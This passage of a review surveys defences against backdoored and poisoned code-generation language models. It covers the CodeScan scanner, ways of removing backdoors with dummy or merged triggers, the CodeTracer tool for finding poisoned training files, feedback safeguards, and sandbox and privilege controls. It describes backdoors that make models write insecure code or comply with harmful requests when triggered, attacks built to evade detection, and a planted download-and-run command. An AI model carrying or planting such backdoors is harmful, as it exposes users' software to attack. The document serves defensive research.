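*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool for detecting poisoning without access to a model's training data or weights. Yan also led the 2024 certificate experiment.

CodeScan relies on the fact that a language model writes one token at a time. Once a poisoned model has the first token of its payload, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess the trigger and can try possible first tokens instead:

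1. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely.
2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each program and collects the model's continuations.
3. It compares the structure of the 20 continuations line by line, ignoring details such as variable names and values. If they have little in common, it moves on to the next token.
4. If a structure keeps recurring, CodeScan reconstructs the shared code and asks another language model, GPT-5 mini, whether it contains the named flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

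In step 3, CodeScan keeps a structure if more than five continuations share it and it is at least twice as common as the runner-up. If no structure meets that standard, CodeScan measures how evenly the continuations are spread, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of continuations with structure *i*. With *K* different structures, *H* has a maximum of log₂ *K*, which it reaches when all of them are equally common. CodeScan gives up on the token if *H* is more than 85% of that maximum. For example, if the 20 continuations split evenly among four structures, *H* is 2, the maximum, and CodeScan moves on. If 14 of them share one structure and the other six split evenly among three, it follows the common one.

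Step 4 is necessary because harmless code also repeats across programs. For instance, a model may list the months after the word "month", whatever the program is about. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary text, treats such repetition as a sign of a backdoor and gave false alarms on 19 of 27 clean models.

The researchers tested CodeScan on the same 27 clean models and on 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters, which they had made using four published attacks. The planted flaws were cross-site scripting, a missing certificate check, and a server that accepts connections from any network. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered code containing the planted flaw from 81 of them. It also flagged two of the clean models, or 7.4%. A scan for one flaw took just under an hour on average. CodeScan also performed well on six poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion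 parameters, and it could recover a payload at poison rates too low for the attack to work reliably.

Much of the accuracy comes from GPT-5 mini. When the researchers skipped step 3 and had it judge every set of continuations, it also caught all the poisoned models and wrongly flagged three clean ones. The structural comparison mainly saves time, cutting the average scan to a third of its length.

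CodeScan can find only the types of flaw that the defender names, so it would miss a model poisoned to recommend one company's software unless the defender thought to look for that. If one downloaded model in 1,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 7.4% would produce about 74 false alarms for every real case, so a positive result would justify an investigation but would not prove an attack. That rate comes from only 27 clean models, so the true rate could be quite different. The four attacks did not include *Poison with Style*, which trained its models on as many secure examples without the trigger as insecure examples with it. Such training might make a model less likely to complete the payload when the trigger is absent.

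### Removing a backdoor

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to retrain the model without the poison, but the owner may not have the data or the money. Further training on clean examples costs less, but the earlier experiments showed that it often leaves the backdoor in place because those examples lack the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can erase an agent's backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it.

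The 2020 team tried *fine-pruning*, which removes the least active parts of a network before training it on clean data. They pruned 80% of the units in the last layer of each model. In GPT-2, the insecure option then came first in only 0% to 4% of cases. Fine-pruning was less effective in Pythia, where the insecure option still came first in 33% of cases after one attack, down from 97%. General accuracy fell noticeably, by about two percentage points in GPT-2 and seven in Pythia.

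Two methods from 2026 remove an unknown backdoor by planting another one. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, began by measuring how a trigger changes a model's activations:

change = average over prompts of ( *h*(prompt with trigger) − *h*(prompt) )

where *h* is the activations at a given layer. They compared different triggers that all made a model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 1.0. This suggests that the triggers work through partly shared machinery, so disabling one might disable the others.

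The defender therefore trains the model to misbehave in response to a trigger the defender chooses, then trains it to behave properly when that trigger appears. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. In the one model where the researchers compared the two approaches, ordinary fine-tuning on examples of refusals left rates of 24–88%. The two-step method needed only 200 examples per step and had little effect on the quality of most models' answers, though Mistral's average score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

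The defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. When the dummy backdoor made a model insult its users, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test attacks designed with their defence in mind.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't require knowing the payload. It is for a developer who is about to fine-tune a model on data that may contain poison. The developer adds four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of random words and inserted into a separate 1% of the examples. After fine-tuning, the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers are partly interchangeable, so each can set off the other's behaviour. Finally, the developer trains the model to answer 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, normally even when one of the added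 triggers is present.

The attacks poisoned 20% of the data and made the models abusive or unhelpful. After the defence, they succeeded at most 3.7% of the time in the two larger models, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 examples often left success rates above 80%. The defence reduced quality more than is apparent from a comparison with the poisoned models. The defended versions of Qwen3-8B followed 77% to 89% of instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a version trained without poison. The number of added triggers also made a large difference. In a smaller model, adding four triggers reduced the success rate to almost zero, but with six it was between 39% and 97%.

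Neither study tested backdoors that produce insecure code, and the results may not carry over to them. Backdoors that switch off a model's refusals plausibly share internal mechanisms, but one that makes a model write code that skips a certificate check may have little in common with one that makes it choose a weak encryption mode. A developer who used a dummy backdoor might then have to guess the exact flaw. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors by editing the weights directly, and its tests include an attack that makes a model insert a secret key into the programs it writes. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning, which trains a model to stop responding to a trigger, worked well against natural backdoors in code models.

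### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

Once someone has noticed a bad suggestion, the defender no longer has to guess the payload. Gao and colleagues use this advantage in CodeTracer, which searches a model's fine-tuning data for the files that taught it the bad behaviour. It needs only the data, the user's prompt and the model's answer, and works in three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, summarises the flaw in the answer, including other ways of writing it, and picks out the relevant piece of code.
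2. A second, smaller model converts that code and every function in the training data into vectors. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the summary and decides whether it has the same unsafe behaviour.

Searching function by function matters because the payload is often a small part of a long file. Each file gets the score of its best-matching function, so the rest of the file can't dilute that score.

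The researchers used a pool of 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. For each standard test, they took 80,000 clean files from the pool and added 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for *TrojanPuzzle*. Across eight attacks and the same three flaws CodeScan looked for, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Ten other tracing methods usually missed more than half. The attacks' success rates ranged from 17% to 89% before the files CodeTracer identified were removed, and were 3% or less afterward. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

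It also missed no more than 2% of the poison in a test with eight million clean files. CodeTracer largely avoids the problem in the false-alarm illustration because it starts from a known bad output and has the language model check only 500 files, however large the corpus. But this limit also makes its near-zero false-alarm rate less impressive than it looks, because the rate in a standard test would have been about 0.6% even if the language model had flagged all 500 candidates.

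CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each standard test. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, 56% to 78% of the flagged files were clean. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poison. Many of the wrongly flagged files may well contain the same unsafe patterns. Removing a few dozen of them does a model no harm and may even help, but a CodeTracer flag alone isn't enough reason for a company to accuse a programmer of an attack.

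Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer against two attacks designed to defeat it, and it missed 5% of the poison in one and 2% in the other. The researchers assume that users report bad suggestions honestly, but someone could file a false report to get a rival's code removed from the training data. They suggest having a person check reports but did not test this. More fundamentally, CodeTracer can't start until somebody notices a flaw, and most developers who used the poisoned generator in Oh and colleagues' laboratory study didn't notice one.

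### Protecting training on user feedback

Researchers have tested few defences for models that learn from their users. Williams and colleagues' filter for bad conversations and the safety classifier for models that learn during a conversation both had some success, but neither dealt with insecure code.

The other safeguards below are only proposals. None of the feedback experiments described so far measured how well they would stop an attacker.

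A company could limit how much feedback it uses from each account on each topic. If it used at most five interactions per account for any one API, the attacker in the rare-API illustration would need 40 accounts. The company could also wait to train on feedback about an API until enough established accounts had contributed, though the model would then learn more slowly about rare libraries.

*Robust aggregation* combines feedback while limiting the influence of extreme contributions. A company could, for example, average each account's ratings and then take the median across accounts, so that an account with 200 ratings would count no more than one with three. This would weaken an attacker who submits many ratings from one account, but it might also discard the most valuable honest feedback. If most users accept any code that works, the few who reject an insecure suggestion are outliers,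 and taking the median removes their influence.

Filtering out odd prompts should work against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* but is less promising for code completion, where the prompt is the user's own program.

A company could also audit each new version by giving it a fixed set of security-sensitive tasks and comparing its flaw rate with that of earlier versions. It would need about 430 answers from each version, for every kind of task it wanted to protect, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. It should also compare the new version with one from weeks earlier. If the flaw rate rose by 0.1 percentage points per release, comparing consecutive releases would not reveal the rise, but it would reach about 14 points after 144 releases, which would take 30 days at Cursor's fastest pace. CodeScan might be fast enough to check for a few named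 flaws between releases, although its tests did not include models poisoned through feedback.

### Limiting the damage in use

A team can also assume its model might be poisoned and try to contain the harm. The table compares four common safeguards based on how each one works rather than on test results.

| Safeguard | Insecure code in the finished program | Command that deletes files | Command that leaks data or gives an attacker control |
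|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning generated code | Catches flaws the scanner recognises | No effect | No effect |
| Sandbox with restricted internet access | No effect | Confines the loss to the sandbox | Blocks connections to unapproved servers |
| Least privilege | Little effect | Protects files the agent can't change | Protects data and systems the agent can't reach |
| Human approval | Works if the reviewer recognises the flaw | Works if the user reads and understands the command | Works if the user reads and understands the command |

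Scanning is the main automatic defence against insecure code, and newer language models have made it much better at finding disguised flaws. Yan, Arora and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 vulnerable snippets, half disguised to get past static analysers and half to get past GPT-4. Without hints about what to look for, GPT-4 identified 36% of the first group and 12% of the second. GPT-5 mini identified about 95% of each. The benchmark contained no secure code, so it doesn't show how often these models raise false alarms. The snippets were also short, and a flaw may be harder to find in a large project.

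A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that gives an agent a copy of the project but keeps it away from the rest of the computer. Hu and colleagues planted a command that downloads a script and runs it. A sandbox that allows connections only to approved servers should stop this payload, unless the attacker's server is on the approved list. Sandboxing doesn't protect against insecure code in the finished work, which does its harm after it leaves the sandbox.

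*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the files, passwords and permissions that its task requires. An agent that fixes a web page, for example, doesn't need the customer database password, and can't leak it without having it. The agent also doesn't need permission to release software, and withholding that permission leaves time for someone to review the code. Least privilege doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also limits the damage from prompt injection and accidental errors.

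Human approval could stop any of these payloads, but it depends on people's attention, and few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. A team would probably do better to let an agent run routine commands inside a sandbox and require approval only for unusual actions, such as contacting a new server. Users would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.
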